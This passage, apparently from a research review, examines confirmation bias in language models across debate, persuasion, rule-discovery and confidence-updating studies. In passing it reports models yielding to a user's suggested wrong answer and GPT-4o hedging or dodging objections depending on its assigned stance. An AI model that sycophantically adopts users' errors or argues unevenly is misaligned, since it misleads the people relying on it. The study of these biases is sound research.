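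Radharapu and colleagues go further and conclude that judges keep to their initial stance whichever models are debating. They base this on the rate of ties, which barely changed when they swapped the debaters. A steady rate fits their conclusion, but it doesn't show that the judge picked the same side each time.

Researchers could fairly easily test how much Haiku's opinions mattered by asking it each question before it read any debate, then looking only at the questions on which it disagreed with the debater. If models still did better on those questions when defending their own view, the judge's opinions couldn't be the reason. Carro and colleagues recommend measuring judges' opinions in future work but did not do so in this study.

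### Why might the arguments against a model's own view be better?

Haiku's opinions can't explain the quality result, because Haiku didn't make those comparisons. GPT-5-chat's opinions are unlikely to explain it either. GPT-5-chat probably shares most of the debaters' views on bribes and fake certificates, so if its opinions had affected its judgments, it should have preferred the arguments for those views.

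Carro and colleagues expected models to attack less when defending their own view, because they would have more arguments in its favour. The defender of an unpopular side also has to address well-known objections, which might make the argument seem more thorough. GPT-5-chat judged the arguments against a model's own view to be only slightly more attacking. It picked them as the less attacking of the pair 46.4% of the time, where no difference would have given 50%. It also preferred them on quality in the consultancies, where there was no opponent to attack. The attacking style therefore probably explains little of the preference for these arguments, unless that preference was just as small.

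Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with lying, though they are cautious about applying it to models, and I think they are right to be. Lying takes people mental effort, and liars often tell longer and more elaborate stories, which a judge might mistake for quality.

A model that follows an instruction to argue one side of a debate isn't hiding anything from whoever gave the instruction. GPT-4o, which showed the same pattern, also answers without a separate reasoning stage in which it could make an extra effort. If the effort shows only as greater length, GPT-5-chat may simply have preferred longer arguments. Comparing pairs of arguments of equal length would show whether it did.

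The prompts may provide a more mundane explanation. In the sequential debates and the consultancies, they described a judge whose personality clashed with the debater's own view, for example a vindictive judge inclined towards vigilante justice. The real judge had no such personality. A model therefore had reason to expect a hostile audience when defending its own view and a sympathetic one when arguing against it. This could easily make its arguments against its own view clearer and more direct.

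GPT-5-chat may also be a poor judge of argument quality. In *Belief Engine* (2026), a model's strength scores for 97 arguments barely correlated with crowd ratings of their quality (r = 0.089). *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that most models' ratings of the same opposing arguments varied widely. Choosing the better of two arguments is probably easier than scoring each one, but Carro and colleagues had no human judges to check GPT-5-chat's choices.

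Any difference in quality between the two sides may be small. When the models in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* scored the answers for each side on a ten-point scale, the gap between the higher and lower scores averaged 1.13 points and was below 2 for every model and type of question. Because this measure ignores which side scored higher, random variation alone makes it positive. Two scores that each vary randomly by about one point will differ by about 1.13 on average, even if the answers are equally good.

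Radharapu and colleagues conclude that models can argue either side about equally well, and their results are consistent with that. However, the judges gave most answers high scores, which leaves little room for a gap between the two sides. The analysis also doesn't separate arguments for the model's own position from arguments against it, so the average could hide a modest bias in either direction.

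### Why RLHF can't get the credit or the blame

All four debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment had been through RLHF, and the experiment included no versions without it for comparison. Their views and debating skills also come from the text they first learned to predict, which surely contains more writing against bribery than in favour of it, so a model that had never been through RLHF might show the same pattern.

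It is easy to speculate that RLHF causes either result. Perhaps people reward arguments they agree with, which would make models better at arguing for popular positions and produce a positive support gap. Or perhaps people reward thorough objections, which would make models better at arguing against any position they are given and produce a negative gap. Carro and colleagues found both kinds of gap, depending on the judge. Testing either explanation would require comparing copies of a model with and without RLHF.

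Nobody appears to have published a direct replication with models released in 2026. The models in the original study are now well behind the best ones, and Carro and colleagues leave open whether the pattern will persist in highly capable models.

### Debates between copies of one model

When a model debates a copy of itself, the two debaters are equally skilled. Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025), in *Bias in the Mirror*, used such debates to test how firmly models hold their opinions. They took the statements of the Political Compass, a political questionnaire, and added some misinformation and some nonsense, such as the claim that drawing circles is much healthier than drawing triangles. A model rated its agreement with each statement from −10 to 10. Two copies then debated the statement over four turns, and a third copy gave a rating before and after reading the debate.

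In the "fair" debates, both copies argued as well as they could. In the "biased" ones, the copy defending the model's original opinion had instructions to argue badly, by hesitating and making vague or illogical points. The table compares the average change in rating with two kinds of ordinary variation: the spread when the model answers the same question repeatedly, and the change when someone rewords the question.

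| Model | Spread across repeats | Change after rewording | Change after fair debate | Change after debate with a weak defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.09 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
| Mistral Large | 1.30 | 0.50 | 1.85 | 4.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 3.45 | 3.60 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Mistral Large's rating changed much more when its original opinion had a weak defender, so the quality of the defence affected the result. Llama 3.1 70B's rating changed almost equally in both cases, so the change had little to do with how well the other copy defended its opinion. Qwen2's rating hardly changed.

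Rennard and colleagues report that fair debates often strengthened a model's original leaning. We would expect this if models argued better for their own opinions, but also if they argued both sides equally well, because the listener is a copy with the same opinions and may find its own side more convincing. This is the same problem as with Haiku, but clearer because the judge and the debaters are the same model. Speaking order also complicates the result, because the copy that agrees with the statement speaks last in the prompts that Rennard and colleagues print, and Carro and colleagues found that speaking second was a large advantage.

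For comparison, twenty people gave their opinions on 16 of the questions before and after fair debates. They were harder to persuade than the models on most topics, and none changed their answer about abortion rights. They were easier to persuade about misinformation and nonsense, where they probably had no firm opinion.

A model may also become partial to a position just because it was told to defend that position. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, assigned ten models to sides in 60 debates on six policy proposals. After each of its three speeches, a model privately estimated its chance of winning. The two sides' chances must add up to 100%, so the average estimate should be 50%. It was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at least 75% sure of winning.

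Debates between copies of the same model gave a similar result, with average confidence rising from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, confidence started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%. It rose less, from 67.0% to 70.1%, when the prompt asked models to think about why their opponent could win as well as why they themselves would.

These numbers measure the models' confidence in winning, not their belief in the proposal, and they don't show that the models argued better as they became more confident. But they suggest that a long debate could gradually replace the preference the experimenter wanted to study. This should be less of a problem with single essays in separate conversations than with three rounds of debate.

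Prasad and Nguyen also report that the side opposing the proposal won about 70% of the time, although they had tried to balance the topics. This kind of advantage could look like reversed confirmation bias if a model answered "yes" to most of the proposals, because it would seem to argue better against its own answers. It could look like ordinary confirmation bias if the model mostly answered "no". The 70% may partly reflect the judges, a panel of six models that often disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. Whatever its cause, the advantage could mislead an experimenter unless the model's "yes" and "no" answers are balanced.

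### Persuading people out loud

Model judges may not react to arguments as people do. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, measured the effect on people directly. They recruited 616 people, with quotas based on the UK census, and asked them to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Some participants then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. For each group, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, to maintain that it had gone too far, or to take no particular stance. They never instructed it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to a model.

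Compared with the control group, people who heard GPT-4o argue that feminism had not gone far enough moved 0.96 points in that direction, while those who heard it argue that feminism had gone too far moved only 0.38 points the other way. Without an assigned stance, GPT-4o moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", which Frantzi and colleagues take as a sign of the model's own leaning. If so, GPT-4o was more persuasive when it argued for the side it favoured. This agrees with Carro and colleagues' debates, where GPT-4o was one of the two models whose ratings fell most sharply when they argued against their own view.

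But the comparison depends on the baseline. If any conversation about feminism with a polite stranger makes people report slightly more supportive opinions, then the conversation without an assigned stance is a fairer baseline than no conversation. Measured from there, one assigned stance moved people by 0.59 points and the supposedly weaker one by 0.75. Frantzi and colleagues also acknowledge that good, widely accepted arguments may be scarcer on one side. With a single topic, there is no way to separate that from the model's leaning.

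Gemini 2.5 Pro coded the transcripts, after agreeing with a human coder on about 92% of decisions in a test set. When GPT-4o argued that feminism had gone too far, it hedged in 89% of conversations and changed the subject to avoid an argument in 55%. In the other two groups, it hedged in 56% to 66% and changed the subject in 21% to 27%. When people disagreed with its assigned stance, GPT-4o addressed their stated reasons 82.7% of the time if it was arguing that feminism had not gone far enough, but 24.5% if it was arguing that feminism had gone too far.

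GPT-4o also offered evidence less often for the second position, in 88% of conversations compared with 98%. This seems to conflict with Carro and colleagues' study, in which GPT-5-chat rated models' evidence as better when they argued against their own view. The findings could both be right, because the tasks were so different. A model given 200 words and told not to concede can prepare a tidy case for almost anything. This may be harder in a live conversation with someone who keeps raising objections, especially if the model is told to hold the stance only "if tenable". GPT-4o has since been retired, and Frantzi and colleagues call for tests on other models.

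Participants rated GPT-4o as about equally persuasive whichever stance it had, even though their opinions changed differently. Asking readers which essay persuaded them more could therefore miss an effect that measuring their opinions before and after reading would detect.

### Do people judge better with arguments for both answers?

If a model argues too well for its own answer, one remedy is to also show people its best case for the other answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tried this in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (2026), with 192 people and GPT-3.5, a much older OpenAI model. Each person answered four difficult two-choice questions on law, surgery or translation into Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question the model freely, and half also saw arguments it had written for each answer.

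The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who used it without seeing arguments for both answers were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model. The arguments may have prevented some mistakes, but people would have done at least as well by accepting the model's answer every time.

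In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spend much longer checking it online, about 20 minutes. Half of them also received questions that GPT-4 had suggested for their research, but they were no more accurate than the others (73% compared with 74%). After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the model and had taken this as support for it. This is confirmation bias in the people checking, and it favours the model's answer whether or not the model is itself biased.

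Nobody in the main experiment saw an argument for the other answer, which might have given them something to look for. A real debate might also help more than two short arguments side by side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the contrast in its title, using judges who held correct or mistaken beliefs before the debate. If this holds up, experiments with weak model judges could underestimate how much people benefit from hearing both sides.

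## Looking for evidence and reasoning towards a favoured answer

Some people who checked GPT-4's answers online were reassured when they found nothing to contradict them. Finding no contradiction should reassure them only if their search could have turned one up. The same problem arises when a model researches a question before arguing about it, because a search that returns mostly supporting evidence leaves little material for the opposing essay. Wason devised his number task to study this kind of search.

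### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) asked 29 psychology students to discover a rule and told them that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed it. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". The students wrote down more triples, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each triple obeyed the rule. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

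One 19-year-old student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. All four obeyed the rule, so she announced that each number was two more than the one before, which was wrong. She then tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99, which also obeyed the rule, and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. This was wrong too. In her next two announcements, she said in different words that the gaps between the numbers were equal, and both were wrong. She then tried 1-4-9, which has unequal gaps. It obeyed the rule, and she found the answer after 17 minutes.

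Her first four triples could not have exposed her mistake, because any three numbers that go up by two are also in increasing order. She needed to try a triple that broke her rule.

Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. They had tried eight triples on average, while the 22 who got it wrong had tried fewer than four. Wason also divided the number of triples that contradicted a student's earlier reasons by the number that fitted them. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the students who were right first time and 0.24 for those who were wrong.

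### Language models on the same task

Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models, three of them both with and without a reasoning stage before each reply, which made eleven settings. They ran 80 games in each setting. Each game started from a triple that fitted four rules, including the hidden one. For example, 97-67-37 fits "all prime", "never increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". The model had up to 45 turns, and in each it stated its guess and then tested a new triple. It was told whether the triple fitted the hidden rule, but not whether its guess was right.

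Their measure of confirmation bias is

$$\text{I:C} = \frac{\text{number of tests that contradict the current guess}}{\text{number of tests that fit the current guess}}$$

They added up the tests from all 80 games, excluding tests made after the first correct guess. A lower ratio means more confirmatory testing.

| Model | Games solved, no reasoning | I:C, no reasoning | Games solved, reasoning | I:C, reasoning |
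|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 0.37 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | – | – | 35% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | – | – | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 73% | 0.66 |

In every setting, the model mostly tested triples that fitted its guess. The ratios look more like those of Wason's unsuccessful students than his successful ones, but the comparison is loose because Wason checked each reason against all later triples, so students scored highly if they kept changing their ideas. One of his successful students tried nine triples, including 6-4-2 and 8-54-98, and each fitted the reason she wrote beside it. If we treated her reasons as guesses, her ratio on the models' measure would be zero.

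Settings with higher ratios tended to solve more games. This doesn't show that confirmatory testing caused the failures, because a model stuck on a wrong guess may keep testing similar triples until the game ends. Those tests lower the ratio, and an unsolved game contributes 45 of them. Of the six settings with reasoning, four had a higher ratio in the games they solved than in those they didn't, but Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B had a lower one.

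### When it makes sense to test what you expect

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) object to calling this behaviour confirmation bias. They call it a positive test strategy, in which people check cases where they expect to find the property they are interested in. Such a test can still prove them wrong, and it is often the test most likely to do so.

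Suppose that 10 of a town's 100 junctions are dangerous. An engineer has a rule for spotting them, which picks out 10 junctions and is right about five. If she inspects a junction that her rule calls dangerous, she has a 50% chance of finding a mistake. If she inspects one of the other 90, her chance is 5 in 90, or less than 6%. More generally, let $t$ be the share of cases that have the property. If the rule picks out about the right number of cases, then

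$$P(\text{mistake} \mid \text{positive test}) = \frac{1-t}{t}\,P(\text{mistake} \mid \text{negative test})$$

A negative test checks a case that lacks the property according to the guessed rule, and a positive test checks one that has it. Positive tests are better at exposing mistakes when the property is rare. The 2-4-6 task is an exception because Wason deliberately designed it so that the typical guess is too narrow, covering only some of the cases that fit the true rule.

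Jhaveri and colleagues reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, like Wason's. That is fair for "at least one odd number", but their test set also includes "all cube numbers", which very few triples satisfy. Whether the guess is narrower than the true rule determines which tests can disprove it. Suppose a game starts from 97-67-37 and a model guesses "all prime". If the true rule is "contains a prime", the model can only discover its mistake by testing a triple that doesn't fit its guess. But if it guesses "contains a prime" and the true rule is "all prime", testing 2-4-6, which fits its guess, would prove the guess wrong.

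The results for different types of rule partly support their reply. With reasoning, the models solved 48% to 92% of games about number properties, a category that includes the narrowest rules, but at most 40% of games about signs, such as "all negative". Overly narrow guesses would produce this pattern, although the models may also produce rules about cubes and primes more readily.

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, criticise the earlier experiment for not tracking how each guess related to the hidden rule. They built games in which the first guess is likely to be too narrow. For example, a model might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, and guess "vertebrates" when the rule is "animals". To find the mistake, it has to try something outside its guess, such as an insect. Across twelve models, those that relied more on positive tests solved fewer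 of the 100 games (a rank correlation of −0.78). GPT-5.2-Chat, the most successful, solved 75% and used positive tests only 27% of the time. The models without reasoning used them 66% to 82% of the time, and the best of these solved 41%.

So at least some recent models use negative tests when the task clearly requires them. This is good evidence that positive testing can worsen results, but it doesn't show why models do it. They may be biased towards their guesses, or they may not generate an alternative.

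*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) favours the second explanation in a related task, where models choose which candidates to measure and get noisy readings. Three models kept going back to candidates they had already measured. Giving the models a menu of ten untried candidates similar to their best ones sharply reduced this and led them to better candidates, though they became worse at picking the best of those they had measured.

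### Why reasoning raised success but not the ratio

All three Qwen3 models solved more games with reasoning switched on, even though their ratios fell. Qwen3-32B's ratio dropped from 0.50 to 0.14 while its success rate rose from 33% to 41%. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that less confirmation bias can't explain the improvement. They suggest that the models may explore for longer and so find harder rules.

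The detailed results support this, because many of the successes without reasoning were lucky first guesses made before any test. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning stage, succeeded nine times, always on its first guess. Excluding first guesses, the three Qwen3 models solved 4, 4 and 8 games without reasoning and 10, 17 and 21 with it. Reasoning therefore helped them learn more from their tests, although fewer of those tests contradicted their guesses.

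This is possible because tests that fit a guess can still be informative. A model that starts from 97-67-37 and guesses "all prime" might test 5-17-19. The triple fits the guess but reverses the order, so either answer gives evidence about whether order matters. A model that reasons may be better at choosing such triples and at working out what the answers imply. It may also make fewer slips, such as guessing "all prime" and then carelessly testing a triple containing 35, which the measure counts as an attempt to contradict the guess.

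In FalsifyBench, by contrast, the stronger reasoning models used fewer positive tests. But the models it compared differ in much more than reasoning, and its games nearly always rewarded negative tests.

### Prompts and fine-tuning that reduce one-sided testing

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts based on experiments with people. One told the model to pick a feature of the example, think of a triple with the opposite feature, and test it. The other asked it to find two rules, one for triples labelled DAX and one for all other triples, labelled MED. With reasoning on, the prompts raised the average success rate over the six settings from 42% to 56% (the mean for the two prompts), and the ratio rose too. Without reasoning, the opposites prompt raised the success rate by 6 percentage points and the two-rule prompt lowered it by 6.

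Reduced bias may not explain the whole gain, because the opposites prompt also explains how to interpret the result of a test, which could help by itself. With this prompt, QwQ-32B went from 50% to 59% while its ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. A similar complication arises when people are given the two-rule version. Klayman and Ha describe an experiment in which it greatly improved success although people made even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as separate hypotheses and looked for examples of each.

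Jhaveri and colleagues then fine-tuned models on tests chosen under the opposites prompt, so that the models would choose similar tests without it. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 41% to 64%. Qwen3-8B's rose from 21% to 35% when it was trained on its own games, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance, and to 59% when it was trained on the larger model's games. Some of the improvement carried over to a different task, in which the model has to work out which objects switch on a machine. Qwen3-32B's success rate on that task rose from 57% to 77%, while Qwen3-8B's hardly improved.

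The researchers also gave the fine-tuned models competition mathematics problems, with up to five more attempts after a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B solved 60% of one set, compared with 33% before fine-tuning. The larger model's gain was too small to rule out chance. The prompt told the models that their answers were wrong, so the test measures how well they look for another solution, not whether they would have doubted the first one.

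In this fine-tuning, the models imitated chosen tests and earned no reward for finding flaws, so it wasn't critique training. But it shows that training on how to test guesses in one task can affect behaviour in another, which makes it more plausible that critique training could spread in a similar way. The models showed no sign of reversed bias. Even after they learned from tests made under the opposites prompt, their ratios on the number task were only 0.31 to 0.38.

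Even a ratio well above 1 would not prove reversed bias, because negative tests are appropriate for a narrow guess. But more negative tests don't always help. In a simpler version of the game, where the prompt listed the possible rules, the opposites prompt roughly doubled the ratios of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, to about 2. Qwen3-14B's success rate did not change, and Qwen3-32B's rose by 2 points.

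### Reasoning towards the first answer

Confirmation bias could also affect what a model writes when it reasons about a question without testing anything. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for this bias in chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step working a model writes before its final answer. They tested three small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, on multiple-choice questions.

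They first measured what each model would answer without any reasoning. For each option $A_i$, they computed the probability $P(A_i)$ that the model gave it, scaled so that the probabilities of all the options sum to 1. The most probable option served as the model's initial belief. They measured the strength of the belief by entropy, divided by its largest possible value for $n$ options:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(A_i)\log P(A_i)$$

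An $H$ of 1 means the model gives all options equal probability. With five options, a model that puts 90% on one and spreads the rest evenly has an $H$ of about 0.29. Calculating $H$ requires running the model on the question only once, rather than asking for the answer five times, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

Wan and colleagues then looked separately at the reasoning the model wrote and at the answer it gave after reading that reasoning. Four larger models voted on which option each piece of reasoning supported. When Mistral-7B had a strong initial belief about a commonsense question, its reasoning was shorter and more likely to support its initial answer. A larger share of the reasoning was about the option the reasoning supported, and less of it explained why the others were wrong.

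A strong belief also seemed to weaken the influence of the reasoning on the final answer. Mistral-7B's final answer depended less on how relevant and explicit the reasoning was for questions where the model was confident than for questions where it was unsure.

These are only correlations, and easy questions could produce many of them, because a model is likely to be confident about an easy question, which also needs little explanation. The analysis also averages over groups of questions with similar entropy, which makes the correlations look stronger than they would for individual questions.

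In a more convincing experiment, Wan and colleagues had Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B read each other's reasoning on two sets of questions. They selected cases where the reasoning supported a different option from the one the model reading it had initially chosen. The models accepted the other's conclusion 57% to 83% of the time when their own initial belief was weak, but only 38% to 51% of the time when it was strong. The strength of a model's initial belief therefore clearly predicts its resistance to an opposing argument. It is harder to say whether the resistance is excessive, because Wan and colleagues' analysis doesn't include how often the rejected conclusion was right.

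Wan and colleagues expected the bias to be strongest for commonsense and social questions, which depend on unstated knowledge, and weakest for mathematics. For Mistral-7B, reasoning helped least where they expected the most bias. Its accuracy fell from 71% to 69% on commonsense questions and rose from 22% to 34% on mathematics. OLMo2-7B doesn't fit this pattern, as reasoning raised its accuracy on the same commonsense questions from 62% to 77%. Wan and colleagues attribute this gain to OLMo2-7B's weaker initial beliefs. A simpler explanation for Mistral-7B's result is that mathematics requires calculation, so written reasoning can help more.

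All three models are much less capable than current ones, and none had the training that teaches recent reasoning models to reconsider an idea partway through their reasoning. The study is therefore more useful for showing how to test for the effect than for estimating how large it is today.

### What follows for arguments on both sides

Perkins's students listed few arguments for the other side until an interviewer pressed them. A model that neglects the other options in its own reasoning might also write a good essay against its answer when told to. So we can't infer a positive support gap from one-sided reasoning or from a low ratio on the number task.

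The results are a reason to check whether the support gap grows as entropy falls. Experimenters should also record whether the model searched for evidence before writing, and what it found. Otherwise they can't tell whether a weak opposing essay reflects poor research, poor writing or both.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, show how to separate some of these stages. They gave ten models, most of them released in 2026, a search tool and a small collection of documents about invented people and events. In runs where the user suggested a wrong answer, GPT-5.6 Sol found at least one document supporting the right answer 41 percentage points less often, and its accuracy fell by 42 points. GLM-5 found such documents as often as it did without the suggestion, but its accuracy fell by 21 points. Claude Opus 5 was unaffected. Because the wrong answer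 came from the user, this is closer to sycophancy than to confirmation bias, but the same method would work for a model's own answer.

Telling models to look for opposing evidence also had mixed effects in these experiments. Models sometimes opened more of the opposing documents but answered less accurately. An experimenter who wants a stronger essay against the roundabout can't assume that more research on its disadvantages will produce one.

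Most of these experiments never varied whose answer the model was testing, so they can't reveal an ownership effect. Xiao and Yu varied something similar. They gave models a record of an unsuccessful search, described as either the model's own work or someone else's, and checked whether the model switched to a better strategy. The label made no statistically detectable difference. Most models switched in more than 80% of runs even after a long unsuccessful search, which left little room for a difference. Qwen3-Next, however, often persisted with the failed strategy. It abandoned the search 8 percentage points more often when the prompt described the search as the model's own. This is the direction expected under reversed bias, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

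## How seeing its own answer changes a model's confidence

Wan and colleagues couldn't tell whether their models resisted opposing reasoning too much, because their analysis didn't include how reliable that reasoning was. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, stated in the prompt how accurate the opposing advice was, so they could calculate how far a model's confidence should move and compare that with how far it did move. Their models held on to answers they could see were their own, but also overreacted to contradiction.

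### Showing or hiding the first answer

Each question asked for the latitude of a city and offered two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, got about three quarters of such questions right. After it had answered, a second prompt gave it advice from another model and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or read only "xx". The prompt also stated the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could choose its answer and its accuracy.

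They also hid Gemma's first answer in half of the conditions by replacing it with "xx" in the second prompt. Gemma had no other record of the answer, so this amounted to erasing its memory, which experimenters can't do to a person.

Across all three kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in an average of 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. With blank advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer, while the averages imply that it changed a hidden one about 12% of the time. That 12% is mostly chance, because a model asked the same question twice will sometimes pick a different option. This random variation is far too small to explain the 46-percentage-point gap under opposing advice.

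Kumaran and colleagues measured Gemma's confidence using the probabilities it gave to the two options, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. Seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on average. This increase was unjustified because the answer contained no new information. Gemma had produced it from the same question, without any written reasoning.

Critics of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, can less easily use the same defence. The model changed 18.1% of its answers when they were visible and 42.6% when they were hidden. Its first answer may have summed up reasoning that it could no longer see, in which case sticking with the answer could be sensible.

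Gemma still read the question when it could see its earlier answer. The researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own correct answers 8.8% of the time, so it was not just copying the visible answer. The effect was about as large with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, which suggests that it doesn't occur simply because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the model.

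### When the answer belongs to another model

In one control, the prompt said that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So seeing the answer made Gemma less likely to change it only if the prompt presented it as Gemma's own.

This is close to the label swap that an argument-writing experiment would need, except that it measures changes of answer instead of essays. Showing the answer made Gemma change it 19.4 points less often when the answer was its own and 1.9 points more often when it was another model's. The 21.3-point difference is an ownership effect in the direction of ordinary confirmation bias.

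The second prompt, unlike the first, also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have given Gemma some reason to favour its own answer. Even so, the other model's answer should have had the larger effect, because it was at least a little new evidence and Gemma's own earlier answer was none. Instead, Gemma ignored the other model's answer, while its own made a large difference.

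Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias. They say they did not find confirmation bias, which they define as giving too much weight to supporting evidence. When the first answer was hidden, agreeing advice raised Gemma's confidence only 1.1 times as much as it should have. Confidence was already too close to the maximum for a fair test when the answer was visible. But changing so few visible answers after opposing advice does count as confirmation bias in the broader sense of the term.

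### Overreacting to contradiction

Suppose that a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. If the model's answer is wrong, the adviser picks the other option with probability 0.7, and if it is right, with probability 0.3. The ratio $x$ is therefore 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{b}{b + x(1-b)} = \frac{0.80}{0.80 + 2.33 \times 0.20} \approx 0.63$$

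By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall from 0.80 to 0.63, and it should keep its answer because 0.63 is still above one half. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule predicts. A drop 2.58 times as large would lower the model's confidence to about 0.37, and it would switch answers. This is only an illustration, because the average covers very different trials and is a poor guide to any single one.

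Such an average can also mislead. When the adviser is right only 50% of the time, its advice on a two-option question is worthless, the correct change is zero, and the ratio has no meaning. The point at which Gemma switched is easier to interpret. Under Bayes' rule, a model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With the first answer hidden, the confidence below which Gemma switched more often than not was much higher:

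| Adviser's accuracy | Correct threshold | Gemma's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Advice no better than a coin toss was usually enough to make Gemma change an answer it had been 75% confident in. Gemma went from nearly always changing its answer just below the threshold to nearly always keeping it just above.

The scale explains part of the difference between Gemma's responses to opposing and agreeing advice, since a model at 0.80 has far more room to fall than to rise. If a model gave all advice too much weight by counting every piece of 70% advice twice, it would fall to 0.42 when the adviser disagreed, which is 2.2 times the correct drop. It would rise to 0.96 when the adviser agreed, which is 1.5 times the correct rise. Gemma's ratio for agreeing advice was only 1.1, so the scale probably doesn't explain the whole difference,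 and Gemma may have been especially sensitive to contradiction.

The larger Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also overreacted, with ratios of 3.40 and 2.44. These ratios overstate their response to opposing advice, because both models lost confidence in their first answer even when the prompt only hid it and asked again.

### Two errors that can cancel out

The next table shows how far each model's final confidence in its first answer was, on average, above or below what Bayes' rule prescribes.

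| Model | Blank advice, answer hidden | Blank advice, answer shown | Opposing advice, answer hidden | Opposing advice, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.00 | +0.21 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.08 | +0.14 | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | +0.14 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

Gemma 3 27B had too much confidence because it could see its own answer, and it lost too much confidence because of the advice. The two errors happened to be about the same size, so they largely cancelled out, and the last column alone makes it look as if the model handled criticism almost perfectly.

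In GPT-4o, overreaction to opposing advice outweighed the tendency to keep a visible answer. With opposing advice, the model changed its answer in 83.8% of trials when the answer was visible and 87.9% when it was hidden. With blank advice, it changed 0.7% of visible answers and 35.2% of hidden ones. A researcher who tested GPT-4o only with opposing advice would conclude that it had almost no tendency to keep its answers.

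Reversed confirmation bias doesn't explain the overreaction, even though the overreaction leaves the model less confident in its own answer than it should be. Gemma overreacted strongly even when it couldn't see which answer it had given, so it wasn't being harsh towards an answer it knew to be its own. Contrary to what reversed bias predicts, it ended up more confident and switched less often when it could see its answer, and it gave up another model's answer about two and a half times as often as its own.

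The results for opposing advice are less consistent. When the researchers subtracted the average boost from seeing the answer, they estimated the ratio for opposing advice at 2.0, lower than with the answer hidden. But a regression on the same data estimated the effect of opposing advice at −0.58 with the answer visible and −0.41 with it hidden, which suggests that models react more strongly to criticism of a visible answer. I wouldn't give this difference much weight, since a model that starts with inflated confidence has more room to lower it, but it would be worth testing with the answer credited to someone else.

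### The same answer in a different turn

The 2025 experiment compared seeing an answer with not seeing it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) always showed the model an answer, but placed it either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. They then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large test of factual knowledge, and measured confidence in three ways.

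| How the researchers measured confidence | Average gap, six open models | Gap, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gives to "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| A percentage stated by the model | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

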